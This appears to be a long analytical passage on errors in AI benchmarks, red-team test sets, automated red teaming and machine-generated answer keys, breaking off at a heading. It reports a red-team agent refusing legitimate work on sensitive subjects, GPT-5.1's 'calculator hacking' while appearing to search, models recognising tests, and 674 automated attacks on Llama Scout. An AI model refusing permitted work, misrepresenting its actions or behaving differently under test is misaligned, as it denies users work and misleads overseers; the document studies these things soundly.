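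OpenAI's audits of two programming tests are easier to misread because they covered only part of each test. One of them, SWE-bench Verified, consists of 500 real faults in open-source software projects. A model reads a description of each fault and writes a repair, and hidden test programs, which serve as the answer key, check whether the repair works. OpenAI created this collection in 2024 by having three engineers review each of 1,699 problems and keeping those without obvious defects.

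OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) re-examined the 138 of 500 SWE-bench Verified problems that the company's o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked every fault they reported. The reviewers found serious defects in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4 per cent).

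In 49 of the 82 problems, the hidden programs required details that the description never mentioned. One problem required a new function called `get_annotation`, so a model that wrote a working repair under any other name would fail. In another 26, the programs checked for extra features. For example, one problem's programs tested for repairs to three faults when the description covered only one. The other seven problems had various defects.

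The rate for the whole test is probably below 59.4 per cent, because the audit covered problems that a model had failed. A key that rejects correct answers makes models fail, so those problems include a large share of such keys. If the other 362 problems were all sound, the rate would be 82 out of 500, or 16.4 per cent. The rate could be higher than 16.4 per cent, because a key can also accept wrong answers. An audit of failures would miss a faulty repair that passes the hidden programs, because it counts as a success.

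Even 16.4 per cent matters when models score near the maximum. If a model could not legitimately solve any of the 82 problems, it could score at most 83.6 per cent. The best published score had risen from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in the six months before the audit, so the test itself could account for much of the apparent slowdown.

Contamination made the errors in the answer keys more harmful. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from their descriptions. On one of them, its written reasoning showed that it knew, from a later version of the software, an unstated detail that the hidden programs checked for. A model that has seen the answers can therefore outscore a more capable model on the problems whose answer keys are wrong.

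OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a newer test of the same kind, and then found similar faults there. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* described an audit of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious based on the instructions, the models' attempts and the hidden programs. AI agents then investigated each flagged task several times, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 to be broken. Engineers also reviewed the flagged tasks, five to a task, and judged 249 to be broken.

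These counts are 27.4 and 34.1 per cent of the 731 tasks, and OpenAI estimates about 30 per cent. The percentages are based on all 731 tasks, but nobody examined the 445 unflagged tasks as closely as the flagged ones. If 10 per cent of the unflagged tasks were also broken, the engineers' figure would rise from 34.1 to about 40 per cent.

| Test | Tasks reviewed in depth | Tasks with faults | Share of whole test |
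|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | All 350 | 147 | 42% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 138 of 500 | 82 | At least 16% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 286 of 731 | 200 to 249 | At least 27% to 34% |

The best score on SWE-bench Pro had reached 80.3 per cent before the audit. If 34.1 per cent of tasks were broken, the model with that score must have passed broken tasks making up at least 14 per cent of the test. Some broken tasks have lenient keys. The engineers named this as the most common problem in 9.4 per cent of the benchmark, and the agents did so in 4.1 per cent. On other broken tasks, a model might have guessed or remembered an unstated requirement.

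OpenAI has an interest in these results, because it sells models that the tests score, and blaming the test is a convenient way to explain a failure. But its specific examples are convincing, and it retracted its own recommendation of SWE-bench Pro. METR corrected its own tasks on a similar scale in January 2026, removing 15 of the original 170 and changing the definitions of another 40, generally because a description was confusing, a model could cheat, or the scoring contained errors.

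Hasty checking may explain some of the faults in *Humanity's Last Exam*. The research organisation FutureHouse used human reviewers and AI to compare the exam's biology and chemistry answers with published literature. It judged about 29 per cent to be wrong or misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. The original reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check the answer fully. Reviewing all 13,000 submissions once would take about 1,100 hours at five minutes each, or 6,500 hours at half an hour each. The 29 per cent may be somewhat too high, because Phan and colleagues accepted questions based on unpublished research, and a correct answer can contradict the literature.

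An agency can estimate the error rate of its own answer key by rechecking a random sample of answers. Reviewing only the questions that models fail finds mistakes quickly, but it can't give an overall error rate. It also biases the corrections, because correcting a failed question can raise a model's score, while wrong answers that earned the model credit stay in the key.

### What a wrong key does to a score

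Consider a test of yes-or-no questions on which a model is right 95 per cent of the time, and a key that is wrong on 10 per cent of them at random. The model gets a mark when it and the key are both right, or when both are wrong:

Measured accuracy = 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.86

The model therefore appears to be right 86 per cent of the time. A perfect model would score 90 per cent. If the agency has set its threshold at 90 per cent, a model with 95 per cent accuracy will appear to fall short on the map.

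A faulty key also brings models' scores closer together. A second model with a true accuracy of 85 per cent would score 78, so a real gap of 10 points would appear as 8. Every model would score 50 if the key were wrong half the time.

If the tester knows the key's error rate e, she can work backwards from the measured accuracy m:

True accuracy = (m − e)/(1 − 2e)

For a score of 86 per cent and an error rate of 10 per cent, this gives 0.76/0.80, or 95 per cent. In practice, she would have to estimate the error rate, for example by rechecking 100 randomly chosen answers. If she found 10 wrong, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5 to 17 per cent, and the model's accuracy from about 90 to 100 per cent. Asking the model more questions would not narrow that range, because the uncertainty comes from the key's error rate.

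Checking fewer questions more carefully can therefore be better. The next table uses invented error rates to compare two ways to spend 1,000 expert hours on yes-or-no questions for a model whose true accuracy is 80 per cent.

| Time per question | Questions | Answers wrong in key | Expected score | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1,000 | 10% | 74.0% | 2.7 points |
| 2 hours | 500 | 2% | 78.8% | 3.6 points |

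The smaller test has a larger margin of error, but its estimate is closer to the true figure. The true figure falls outside the larger test's expected range of 71.3 to 76.7 per cent.

These calculations assume that the model and the key make unrelated mistakes, which is doubtful when both rely on the same sources. Suppose a model and the key give the same wrong answers to 10 per cent of questions and correct answers to the rest. The model will score 100 per cent, and a more accurate model that corrects some of those mistakes will score less. This could easily happen with a key built on an agency's own assessments, such as American assessments of Iraq's weapons before 2003. The formula cannot correct for shared mistakes, and a second expert who had relied on the same assessments might not notice them.

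### A correct key that misses the outcome

A test with a correct answer key can still be a poor guide to what people can do with a model. In biology, a written test can be compared with a real-world trial, which is rarely possible. The Virology Capabilities Test (2025) asks about laboratory methods and how to fix experiments that go wrong. Virologists wrote and reviewed its 279 questions, 172 of which need an image. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that experts scored 21.1 per cent on the text-only questions and that the newer model it covers was among the highest scorers.

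An expert score of 21.1 per cent doesn't mean the key is wrong. Questions can have several correct statements, and a strict marker gives credit only for the complete set. An expert who judged each of five statements correctly three times in four would get all five right only 24 per cent of the time. The questions may also fall outside the experts' specialities.

People often read high scores on such tests as a sign that models could help beginners do dangerous laboratory work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use leading language models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet without language models. Participants worked alone on a set of laboratory tasks over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Staff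 marked the results without knowing which group each participant was in.

Four of the 77 people with access to language models completed the core sequence of tasks (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without access (6.6 per cent). The difference is far too small to distinguish from chance. Before the trial, a panel of subject experts and superforecasters had predicted completion rates of 27 per cent with models and 12 per cent without.

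So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit from the models. The 95 per cent interval for the success rate of the group with models runs from about a quarter of the other group's rate to 2.6 times that rate. The researchers calculated that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The group with models did better on four of the five tasks and got further through most of the steps. After the trial, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks and estimated that models multiply the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

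The written test and the trial differ in at least three ways, so the gap between their results has no single explanation. One is that participants in the trial used models from mid-2025, which the researchers had chosen partly for their scores on the virology test, and developers have since released much stronger ones. A newer model's test score therefore can't be compared directly with the trial's result.

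The written test and the trial also differed in who wrote the questions. On the test, an expert has phrased each question in the right technical terms, and the model answers alone. A beginner has to work out what to ask and may not notice when the answer is wrong. In the trial, 40 per cent of those with models never gave them an image to look at. However, low use does not seem to be the main explanation, because people who used the models more did no better on the one task where the researchers could check this.

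The tasks also required steady hands and a trained eye, which a correct written answer does not provide. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because a video can show a technique that is hard to describe.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) gave beginners written and computer-based questions, including the virology test, and so helps to separate the effect of the participants from the effect of the tasks. Access to models raised their accuracy from about 5 per cent to over 17. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure appears to be an odds ratio, and the accuracies differ by a factor of about 3.4. Beginners can evidently get useful answers from a model when the task is to answer questions, though on one test that required long written answers they did no better with models than without. Because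 the study and the trial had different participants, the comparison only suggests that physical work accounts for much of the gap.

An intelligence agency could find a similar gap between a model's score on questions about missiles and its value to a new analyst, who might ask it the wrong questions or believe its mistakes. Measuring that value directly takes a lot of people's time. Participants in the trial attended an average of 37 four-hour sessions each, or about 22,600 hours together, and the main result was still inconclusive. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in completion from 6.6 to 13.2 per cent, the researchers would have needed about 320 people in each group and roughly 95,000 hours in total.

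## Red-team test sets and the questions they did not anticipate

Red teams look for prompts on which a model fails, but like experts who write test questions, they can cover only the subjects they think of. A tester can save the prompts a red team finds, add marking rules and give the same prompts to every later model. This makes the test easy to repeat, but it covers only what its writers had thought of when they finished it.

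### From findings to a fixed test

Knight, Deshpande and colleagues (2025) built *FORTRESS*, a red-team test set, at Scale AI. Experts wrote 1,010 prompts meant to get dangerous help from a model, and the company published 500 of them. The prompts cover weapons of mass destruction and explosives, political violence and terrorism, and crime and financial fraud. The writers used only unclassified information.

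Each prompt has four to seven yes-or-no questions about the model's reply. If a prompt asked for help with benefit fraud (an invented example), one question might be whether the reply lists the documents to forge. Each prompt also has a harmless counterpart, such as a question about how benefit offices detect forgeries, to test whether the model refuses too much. Both scores below run from 0 to 100, and lower is better.

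| Model | Risk score | Over-refusal score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.09 | 21.8 |
| o1 | 21.69 | 5.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.29 | 1.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 78.05 | 0.06 |

Developers have since replaced all four models, but the results show why the harmless prompts are needed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet has the best risk score but the worst over-refusal score, and a model that refused everything would have a perfect risk score.

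Yes-or-no questions also let testers use language models as judges. In *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026), which adapts the test to a Korean setting, three models answer each question and the majority decides. If each judge were wrong 10 per cent of the time, the majority would be wrong 2.8 per cent of the time if their mistakes were unrelated, but still 10 per cent if they all made the same mistakes.

A model that refuses to discuss nerve agents and a model that knows nothing about them could both get a risk score of 0. To map a model's capabilities, a tester would need a version without safeguards, like those that developers often supply to CAISI.

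### Failures found by searching

In a post based on a December 2024 workshop, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends comparing versions of a model with and without safeguards. The post also distinguishes red teaming from capability elicitation (testing a system to learn what it can do), although people often use the terms interchangeably. CSET concludes that red teaming as currently practised gives no quantifiable measure of risk, and that a search that finds nothing does not prove a model safe.

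How often a red team's attempts succeed depends on how the team searches. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 people to defeat protected language models in 30 challenges. About 2 per cent of the attempts succeeded, but people eventually solved 49 per cent of the challenges they tried. More than a quarter of all attempts were on the hardest challenge, and excluding them raises the success rate to about 2.6 per cent. None of these figures measures how often the models would fail in ordinary use.

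Saving the failures as a test set adds another bias. Suppose models G and H each fail on 10 per cent of all queries, and their failures are unrelated. If a red team saves 300 of G's failures as a test set, G fails all 300 and H fails about 30. H appears to fail a tenth as often, although the two models are equally good. A developer that tests each new model on its predecessor's failures could therefore measure a large improvement even if the new model is no better.

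A tester who wants a failure rate needs a random sample of the queries people send. A red team can still help by showing which types of query to sample more heavily.

### The lag

Even a test set that covered every type of query when its writers finished it would gradually become incomplete. Users find new purposes for a model, developers give it new tools, and events give people new subjects to ask about. Someone then has to notice each new type of query, write questions about it and check the answers.

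Suppose a team finishes a complete test set in January, an agency tests a model with it in June, and analysts use that model until the following June. Each month, the share of queries belonging to types that did not exist in January rises by 1.5 percentage points. The model correctly answers 90 per cent of queries of the older types and 60 per cent of queries of the newer ones.

| | Queries of newer types | Accuracy on the set | Accuracy in use |
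|---|---|---|---|
| January | 0% | 90% | 90% |
| June, when the agency tests | 7.5% | 90% | 88% |
| The following June | 25.5% | 90% | 82% |

Repeating the test would not reveal the decline, because the set contains none of the newer types.

CSET calls red-team results a snapshot and notes that companies choose testers and scenarios based on the harms they predict, so testers may not be looking for a harm nobody predicted. It suggests letting a small group of ordinary users try a model before release, as software companies do, because they may behave in ways the red team did not expect. OpenAI acknowledges a similar problem with its own conventional tests, which favour situations that have occurred before and require someone to know what harm to measure.

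GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something, a failure OpenAI named "calculator hacking". A tester who had never seen this behavior would have had little reason to write a test for it.

### Tests compared with live traffic

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, published by OpenAI in June 2026, compares tests made of difficult prompts with samples of real use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying details and cut each one off after a user message. They had a new model write the next reply, and a model judge checked it for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the new model's release, they ran the same checks on its real conversations. The study used about 1.3 million conversations in total, from August 2025 to March 2026.

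OpenAI compared replayed conversations with its usual alternative, a set of prompts on which earlier models had misbehaved. Where the rate of a misbehaviour changed by at least half from one model to the next, the replayed conversations correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases. The prompts did so in 7 of 13, about as often as guessing would. This is the best evidence here that a collection of past failures is a poor guide to how a model behaves in ordinary use, although 13 cases are few and OpenAI was testing its own method.

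The replays were less successful at predicting exact rates. For GPT-5.4, they did no better overall than assuming that each rate would match the previous model's. They also predicted 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 replies, but there were 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the largest errors to differences between the replay system and the live one. When they isolated the effect of using older conversations, the largest error was a factor of about 2.5.

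Real conversations also look less like tests, which matters because a model that can recognise a test may behave differently during it. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 which conversations were tests, it identified about 99 to 100 per cent of those from conventional tests, but labelled only about 5 per cent of both real and replayed conversations as tests.

Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, used recent OpenAI models to replay about 100,000 much older conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. For three of those models, the predicted rates of misbehaviour were on average within a factor of about three of the real rates. Errors were about 37 times larger for the six kinds of misbehaviour most connected with tool use and longer tasks, which are scarce in WildChat. This fits the idea of a lag, but WildChat's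 volunteers may differ from ChatGPT's users in other ways, so age alone may not explain the errors.

No published study appears to measure directly how quickly a red-team set stops covering what people ask. The OpenAI studies measure a related quantity, how well old conversations predict known kinds of misbehaviour. They also exclude business accounts, so they don't show how professional analysts' questions change.

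Even a large sample can miss rare failures, just as it can miss harmful conversations in the nuclear classifier's traffic. A replay of one million conversations would probably not include a failure that occurs once in 10 million.

### Estimating what the log has missed

An agency that keeps a log of its analysts' queries can estimate how many future queries will be of types it has never seen. Alan Turing and I. J. Good worked on this kind of problem at Bletchley Park in the 1940s, as *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023) recounts. Biologists now use such estimates to decide how many more genomes they need to sequence. The Good–Turing rule is:

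Share of future queries of unseen types ≈ N₁/n

Here n is the number of queries in the log, and N₁ is the number of types that appear exactly once. If 90 of 2,000 queries belong to types seen once, the estimate is 90/2,000, or 4.5 per cent, so about 45 of the next 1,000 queries should be of types not in the log.

The rule works because the next real query is in almost the same position as a query removed from the log. A removed query's type is missing from the other 1,999 only if that query was the sole example of its type, which is true of 90 of the 2,000 queries. The next query therefore has about a 90 in 2,000 chance of being a type not already in the log.

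The estimate has a margin of error. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that the best possible method has a worst-case mean squared error between 0.25/n and 0.617/n, where n is the number of queries. For 2,000 queries, that is a root-mean-square error between about 1.1 and 1.8 percentage points. The typical error for a particular log may be smaller.

The rule assumes that queries are independent and that their mix stays the same. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) gives the mathematics for samples drawn independently from any fixed distribution. A war or a new search tool would change the distribution, and nobody could measure the change from the old log. Queries are also not independent when analysts ask follow-up questions. If one analyst asks about a new subject five times in an afternoon, that subject no longer counts as seen once, and the estimate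 will be too low. Counting each query type once per conversation would reduce this problem.

The estimate also depends on how query types are defined. It will approach 100 per cent if every different wording counts as a separate type, because almost every query will be unique, but it may be close to zero if "military questions" is a single type, even though important gaps remain.

A dated log also lets the agency check whether use is stable. It could sort its first 2,000 queries into types and then count how many of the next 500 fit none of them. If use is stable, it should expect 22 or 23. If it counts 60, analysts' questions are changing and the 4.5 per cent figure is out of date. Repeating this count every month against a red-team set would measure the lag that the published studies leave out.

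Testers can also use the log to separate two kinds of gap in the test set. Suppose the types in the set account for 80 per cent of logged queries, so about 20 per cent of future queries will fall outside it. If the set covers none of the types not yet seen in the log, those types make up 4.5 percentage points of the gap. The other 15.5 points come from types already in the log, so testers could start writing questions for them immediately. The rule does not identify the unseen types or show whether the model will answer them correctly.

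### Red teaming by machine

Automated red teaming can shorten the time between noticing a subject and testing it. A program repeats four steps:

1. It proposes a prompt, often by changing an earlier one.
2. It sends the prompt to the model under test.
3. It scores the reply, usually with a model judge.
4. It saves the prompt if the model failed in a way that differs from the failures already saved.

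A red-teaming program that searches only for successful prompts may collect 500 rewordings of one failure. One method, Rainbow Teaming, searches for variety as well as success, according to *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026). One way to search for both is to divide prompts into categories and keep the most effective prompt in each, even if it is weaker than many prompts in another category.

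Dheekonda and colleagues at the security company Dreadnode built an agent that chooses and runs the tests after a person describes the goals. One operator used it to run 674 attacks on Meta's Llama Scout in about three hours, with a reported success rate of 85 per cent. They claim that the agent cuts weeks of work to hours, but they base this on the demonstration and did not time a human team on the same job. Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested* adds that a full assessment would take days and that Llama Scout is a medium-sized model from April 2025. One model, Kimi 2.5, wrote the attacks and judged the replies, so any mistake in how it classified harmful replies could have affected both steps.

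The 674 attacks covered 68 goals, or about ten attacks per goal. The agent tried many approaches to each goal, but someone had to tell it what to look for. More attacks on those 68 goals would not cover a subject that nobody had thought to ask about.

Mulla and colleagues have broader evidence on automation from 30 challenges. People who used it solved 69.5 per cent of the challenges they tried, against 47.6 per cent for those who worked by hand. But people were not randomly assigned to the two methods, so those who wrote programs may have been more skilled or more persistent. The researchers also counted any session with more than 1,000 requests as automated. In some challenges that called for creative thinking, successful people who worked by hand were about five times faster than those who used automation.

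The challenges also had a definite sign of success that the platform could verify, but an automated search for wrong answers in intelligence work would often have no such sign.

In May 2026, Dheekonda told Help Net Security about further limits of the agent. It sometimes refuses legitimate work on sensitive subjects, such as self-harm and chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, because its underlying model classifies the operator's aim as harmful. Dheekonda and colleagues chose Kimi 2.5 for this reason, but an agency may not be able to use whichever model refuses least. Nobody has formally compared the agent with expert red teamers. Dheekonda said skilled people still do better at long chains of reasoning, in social situations that depend on context, and where there are few earlier attacks to learn from.

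That last weakness matters most for the lag, because a new query type has little history. Automation can quickly extend a test on a familiar subject, but people may still have to find unfamiliar subjects themselves.

A tester can use a version of the Good–Turing rule to decide which search program to run next. *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2011) estimates a program's chance of finding a new item of interest by dividing the number of such items it has found exactly once by its number of attempts. If one program has found 20 kinds of failure exactly once in 1,000 attempts, its next attempt has about a 2 per cent chance of finding a new kind. If another has found five kinds exactly once in 1,000 attempts, its chance is about 0.5 per cent, so the first program should go next. The calculation assumes that each program keeps searching in the same way, so it gives only a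 rough guide for a program that learns from its successes.

The loop finds questions but does not supply correct answers. A judge can often tell from a reply alone whether it contains dangerous instructions, but not whether a missile count is right. For questions like the missile count, the program can save only failures that are visible without an answer key, such as a citation to a document that does not exist or two probabilities that contradict each other. A machine that generates each question together with its answer could sometimes provide the missing answer key.

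### Predicting success from a question's demands

Another way to deal with a new query type is to predict a model's performance from what the questions require. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* does this with 19 ratings per question, which together form the question's demand profile. Eleven ratings cover abilities such as logical reasoning, identifying relevant information and understanding other people's beliefs. Five cover fields of knowledge, and two cover how unusual the question is and how long it takes. These 18 ratings run from 0 to 5 or more. The nineteenth is the chance that a guess is wrong, which is 75 per cent for a multiple-choice question with four options.

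*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) reports that GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 public benchmarks on the 18 scales, producing 289,944 ratings. On a sample, its ratings had an average correlation of 0.86 with those that five people had agreed on.

The researchers then ran 15 models on all the questions and marked the answers. They define a model's ability on a scale as the level at which it succeeds half the time on questions whose other demands are no higher. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, has an ability of 4.3 for knowledge of the natural sciences. In a simplified example from the paper, a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a question has demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail because the question demands level 4 of the second ability and the model has only level 2.

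For more exact predictions, the researchers trained a separate program for each model on the 19 ratings and the marked answers. They measured how well it distinguished successes from failures using AUROC, the chance that it rates a random success as more likely to succeed than a random failure. Guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5. Mandel and Barnes compared senior and junior analysts in the same way. The calibration error in the table is the average gap between predicted and observed success rates.

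| Questions to predict | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| From tasks in the training data | 0.84 | 1 point |
| From new tasks | 0.81 | 2 points |
| From new benchmarks | 0.75 | 4 points |

On new tasks, a language model trained on the text of the questions, which needs much more compute, predicted success with an AUROC of 0.79 and a calibration error of 7 to 8 points. The main benefit of demand profiles on these tasks was better calibration. This helps with a capability map because a program can estimate the average success rate for each cell without knowing which questions the model will get wrong. But a pooled figure, like any average score, can hide overestimates on some query types that offset underestimates on others.

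Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary for general readers, reports an accuracy of about 88 per cent in predicting whether models such as GPT-4o will succeed on new tasks. The closest figure in the preprint is an AUROC of 0.88 for GPT-4o, which is not an accuracy and applies to tasks in the training data. The AUROC for GPT-4o on new tasks was 0.85. Accuracy also depends on the mix of questions, as it did for the nuclear classifier. A program that always predicted success for OpenAI's o1 would be right 84 per cent of the time.

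An analyst could use this method on a type of query that has no answer key. A model would rate her questions on the 19 scales, inside her own network if they were secret, and the program would return a probability of success for each. Nobody would need to know the answers, because the program would have been trained on public questions. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) considers a similar use in ordinary jobs, with a model doing the rating instead of an expert.

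The prediction is most likely to fail on questions unlike those in the training data. The paper attributes the fall to 0.75 mainly to gaps in the mix of demands its benchmarks cover and to a shortage of questions hard enough for the best models. The fall was largest for reasoning models. Only about 300 of the questions were useful for measuring the ability to understand other people's minds, so predictions for questions about an enemy commander's intentions would rest on little data.

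Secrecy causes a more basic problem. Every question used to train the program had a recorded answer, so the program has little basis for recognising one that public information cannot settle. For example, "How many missiles did this country show at its 2015 parade?" and "How many does it have in storage today?" require similar reasoning and knowledge of military affairs. A model may have read the answer to the first, but even a very capable model cannot work out the second if the number is secret. The rating for unusual questions might capture part of the difference, but the program could still give the second question a 70 per cent chance of success when the real chance is close to zero.

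The ratings may also leave out whatever determines success. *Beyond the high score* (2025) reports an attempt to predict how AI agents would score when interacting with other agents. For several entries, the demands predicted little of the variation in scores, and for two weak entries, the predictors did no better than always guessing the average. The researchers suggest that the ratings were not informative enough or that something unrated affected the results. Much intelligence work also depends on how other people behave.

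An agency can check the program's predictions for a new type of question by marking a small sample of the model's answers. If the program predicts 80 per cent success and the model gets only 20 of 40 questions right, the prediction was almost certainly too high. But for questions about secret missile stocks, the agency may not have even 40 correct answers to mark against.

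## Generating questions and answer keys by machine

An agency that lacks even 40 correct answers might ask a language model to write both the questions and the answers. But a model working from memory can only write a test that it could pass itself. Developers avoid this limit by giving the question writer privileged information, meaning a document, database or tool that the tested model cannot use. For example, a model that can't reliably multiply two eight-digit numbers unaided can still write the question, run a calculator program and record the result. FABench's question writers also had privileged information, because they could see how events had turned out.

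### AutoBencher's search for hard topics

Li, Kaiyom and colleagues (2024), in *AutoBencher*, built an early system of this kind at Stanford. The models they used are long out of date, but the design shows each step clearly. The user states what a good test should be like, and a program searches for topics that fit. AutoBencher uses four measures:

- Salience is whether a topic matters enough to test. In most subjects, its Wikipedia article must have at least 500,000 views.
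- Difficulty is the error rate of the best model.
- Separability is the average distance between the models' accuracies and their mean.
- Novelty is 1 minus the rank correlation between the models' accuracies on the new test and the accuracies that older tests would predict.

A topic has to pass on salience, and the other three measures give its score:

Score = novelty + difficulty + 10 × separability

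On economics, AutoBencher's test scores about 1.01 (0.43 + 0.321 + 0.26), compared with about 0.30 (0.13 + 0.056 + 0.11) for the human-written tests.

The search for a topic in economics, history or science repeats five steps:

1. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo proposes five topics.
2. The program drops any that fail on salience.
3. GPT-4 Turbo reads Wikipedia articles on each remaining topic and writes 50 questions with answers.
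4. A weaker model, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo, answers without the articles, and GPT-4 Turbo marks the answers.
5. The program adds each topic and its accuracy to a log, which GPT-4 Turbo reads before proposing the next five.

After eight rounds, AutoBencher tests 17 models on the topics, picks the topic with the best score and has GPT-4 Turbo write a few hundred new questions on it. It needs the new questions because a topic can look hard by chance with only 50 questions. For mathematics, GPT-4 Turbo writes Python code that computes each answer, and for other languages it uses a translation system. AutoBencher also looks for harmful requests, as automated red teaming does, and needs no privileged information for these because the right response is always to refuse.

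A run costs about $60 in model fees, including the tests of all 17 models. *Humanity's Last Exam* paid more than three times that amount for each published question.

| Subject | Best model's error rate, human-written tests | Best model's error rate, AutoBencher |
|---|---|---|
| History | 10.3% | 44.0% |
| Economics | 5.6% | 32.1% |
| Science | 40.0% | 47.5% |
| Mathematics | 38.6% | 51.4% |
| Other languages | 60.6% | 11.3% |

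Li and colleagues write that the improvements hold in every subject, but the last row shows the opposite. The two figures may have been swapped by mistake.

The search also found weaknesses that broad subject scores had hidden. Google's Gemini Pro ranked sixth on average on the human-written economics tests but 16th of 17 on Fordism, the system of mass production named after Henry Ford. OpenChat 3.5, a small open model, rose from eighth to second. A capability map should show gaps like these, but AutoBencher can't show how common they are because it looks for surprising topics.

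### Errors in the generated keys

Li and colleagues had people check the finished tests and found that about 5 per cent of the answers in the key were wrong. The rate was about 3 per cent in mathematics and economics and 7 per cent in history and science. Mistakes in the key can therefore explain at most about 7 points of the 44 per cent error rate in history.

Computer science students checked the mathematics. For the other subjects, crowdworkers compared each answer with a paragraph that GPT-4 Turbo had selected from the source article, or with the whole article if the paragraph wasn't enough. As with the test built from RAND's reports, this checks only whether an answer matches its source. A question can be bad even when its answer does match. One published example is "What is the 13C / 12C ratio of buried sedimentary organic matter below normal?" The recorded answer is 2.0 to 2.5 per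 cent below normal, but a reader without the article would struggle to understand the question.

A search for hard topics also tends to find topics with faulty answer keys. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 80 per cent on two topics, and the key is wrong on 2 per cent of one and 20 per cent of the other. If the model's answer never matches a wrong key, it will score 78.4 per cent on the first topic and 64 per cent on the second, so the search will select the second. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), which presents a newer system for generating tests, warns of an extreme case in which an agent rewarded only when models fail can write impossible tasks.

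Programs can catch some faults. Bouzenia and Pradel (2026), in *BenchMeUp*, generated software tests from written descriptions, and 189 of the 196 packaged problems ran from start to finish. They caution that a problem can run properly and still be invalid. Models can also find faults in tests that people wrote. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) reports that model auditors found 12 defects in ScienceAgentBench, a test that experts had already checked several times. The test's creators confirmed all 12 defects.

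### One model charting another

AutoBencher needs a person to name the subjects. Lu, Hu and Clune (2025), in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, left that to a model as well. One model, the "scientist", invents tasks to find out what another model, the "subject", can do. In their main experiment, GPT-4o played both parts. Each round has four steps:

1. A program shows the scientist a random sample of earlier tasks. The first ones are trivial, such as repeating a greeting.
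2. The scientist proposes a new kind of task and writes it as a short program, with instructions and a way to score the answer. It checks how easily the subject solves the task and adjusts the difficulty.
3. The scientist compares the proposal with the most similar earlier tasks and discards it if it adds nothing interesting.
4. The subject attempts the task several times. The program records a capability if the subject consistently succeeds and a failure if it consistently fails.

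After 5,000 rounds, this process had produced 1,330 tasks in 25 groups, from logic puzzles to legal interpretation, at about 10 cents each. GPT-4o solved a riddle with 17 clues but failed to carry out a sequence of three arithmetic operations.

The chart is incomplete, since about 20 per cent of proposals were still new at the end. It also depends on which model acts as the scientist. When Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet took that role with GPT-4o as the subject, it produced 2,873 tasks in 46 groups, many of them more abstract. An agency that wanted a map of its own analysts' questions would have to supply the query types. *Automated Capability Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2025) comes closer to such a map by first having models divide a subject into a list of capabilities. It covers 78 capabilities in mathematics with more than 8,500 tasks, and estimates a model's accuracy across the list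 by testing the most informative ones.

Lu and colleagues paid crowdworkers 25 cents per task to check the tasks and the automated marks, with up to two minutes for each. The workers judged 92.2 per cent of the tasks clear and valid, and the automated marks matched theirs with an F1 score of 0.86. How good that score is depends on how often GPT-4o succeeded, because a judge that passed every answer would also have scored 0.86 if the workers judged three-quarters of the answers correct. The automated marks were slightly too generous, and agreement was lower on very difficult tasks. The crowdworkers may have been wrong in some of those cases, since two minutes is little time to mark a very difficult task.

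One of the paper's examples seems to have misled both the model and its reviewers. The task describes three views of a solid object. Taken literally, the description makes the front view 7 units tall (a 4-unit square under a 3-unit triangle) and the side view 5 units tall, so no object fits both. GPT-4o described a pyramid that is 3 units high with a total height of 5, and the paper presents this as a surprising success.

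*MANTRA* (2026), which generates tests of whether an AI agent follows a written manual, reports a more thorough human check. A language model writes a formal description of the procedure and a separate set of checks on the agent's actions, and a logic program tests whether the two are consistent. This produced 285 tasks in six domains. The researchers inspected every case that had passed the automatic test. They found none in which the model had made the same mistake in both the description and the checks, though they removed a few cases with other problems. The bound used for the nuclear classifier would put the true rate of such shared mistakes below about 1 per cent, but it assumes that the cases are independent, and these come from a small number of manuals. The researchers also did not review the cases that the automatic test rejected.

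### Errors that the writer, judge and model share

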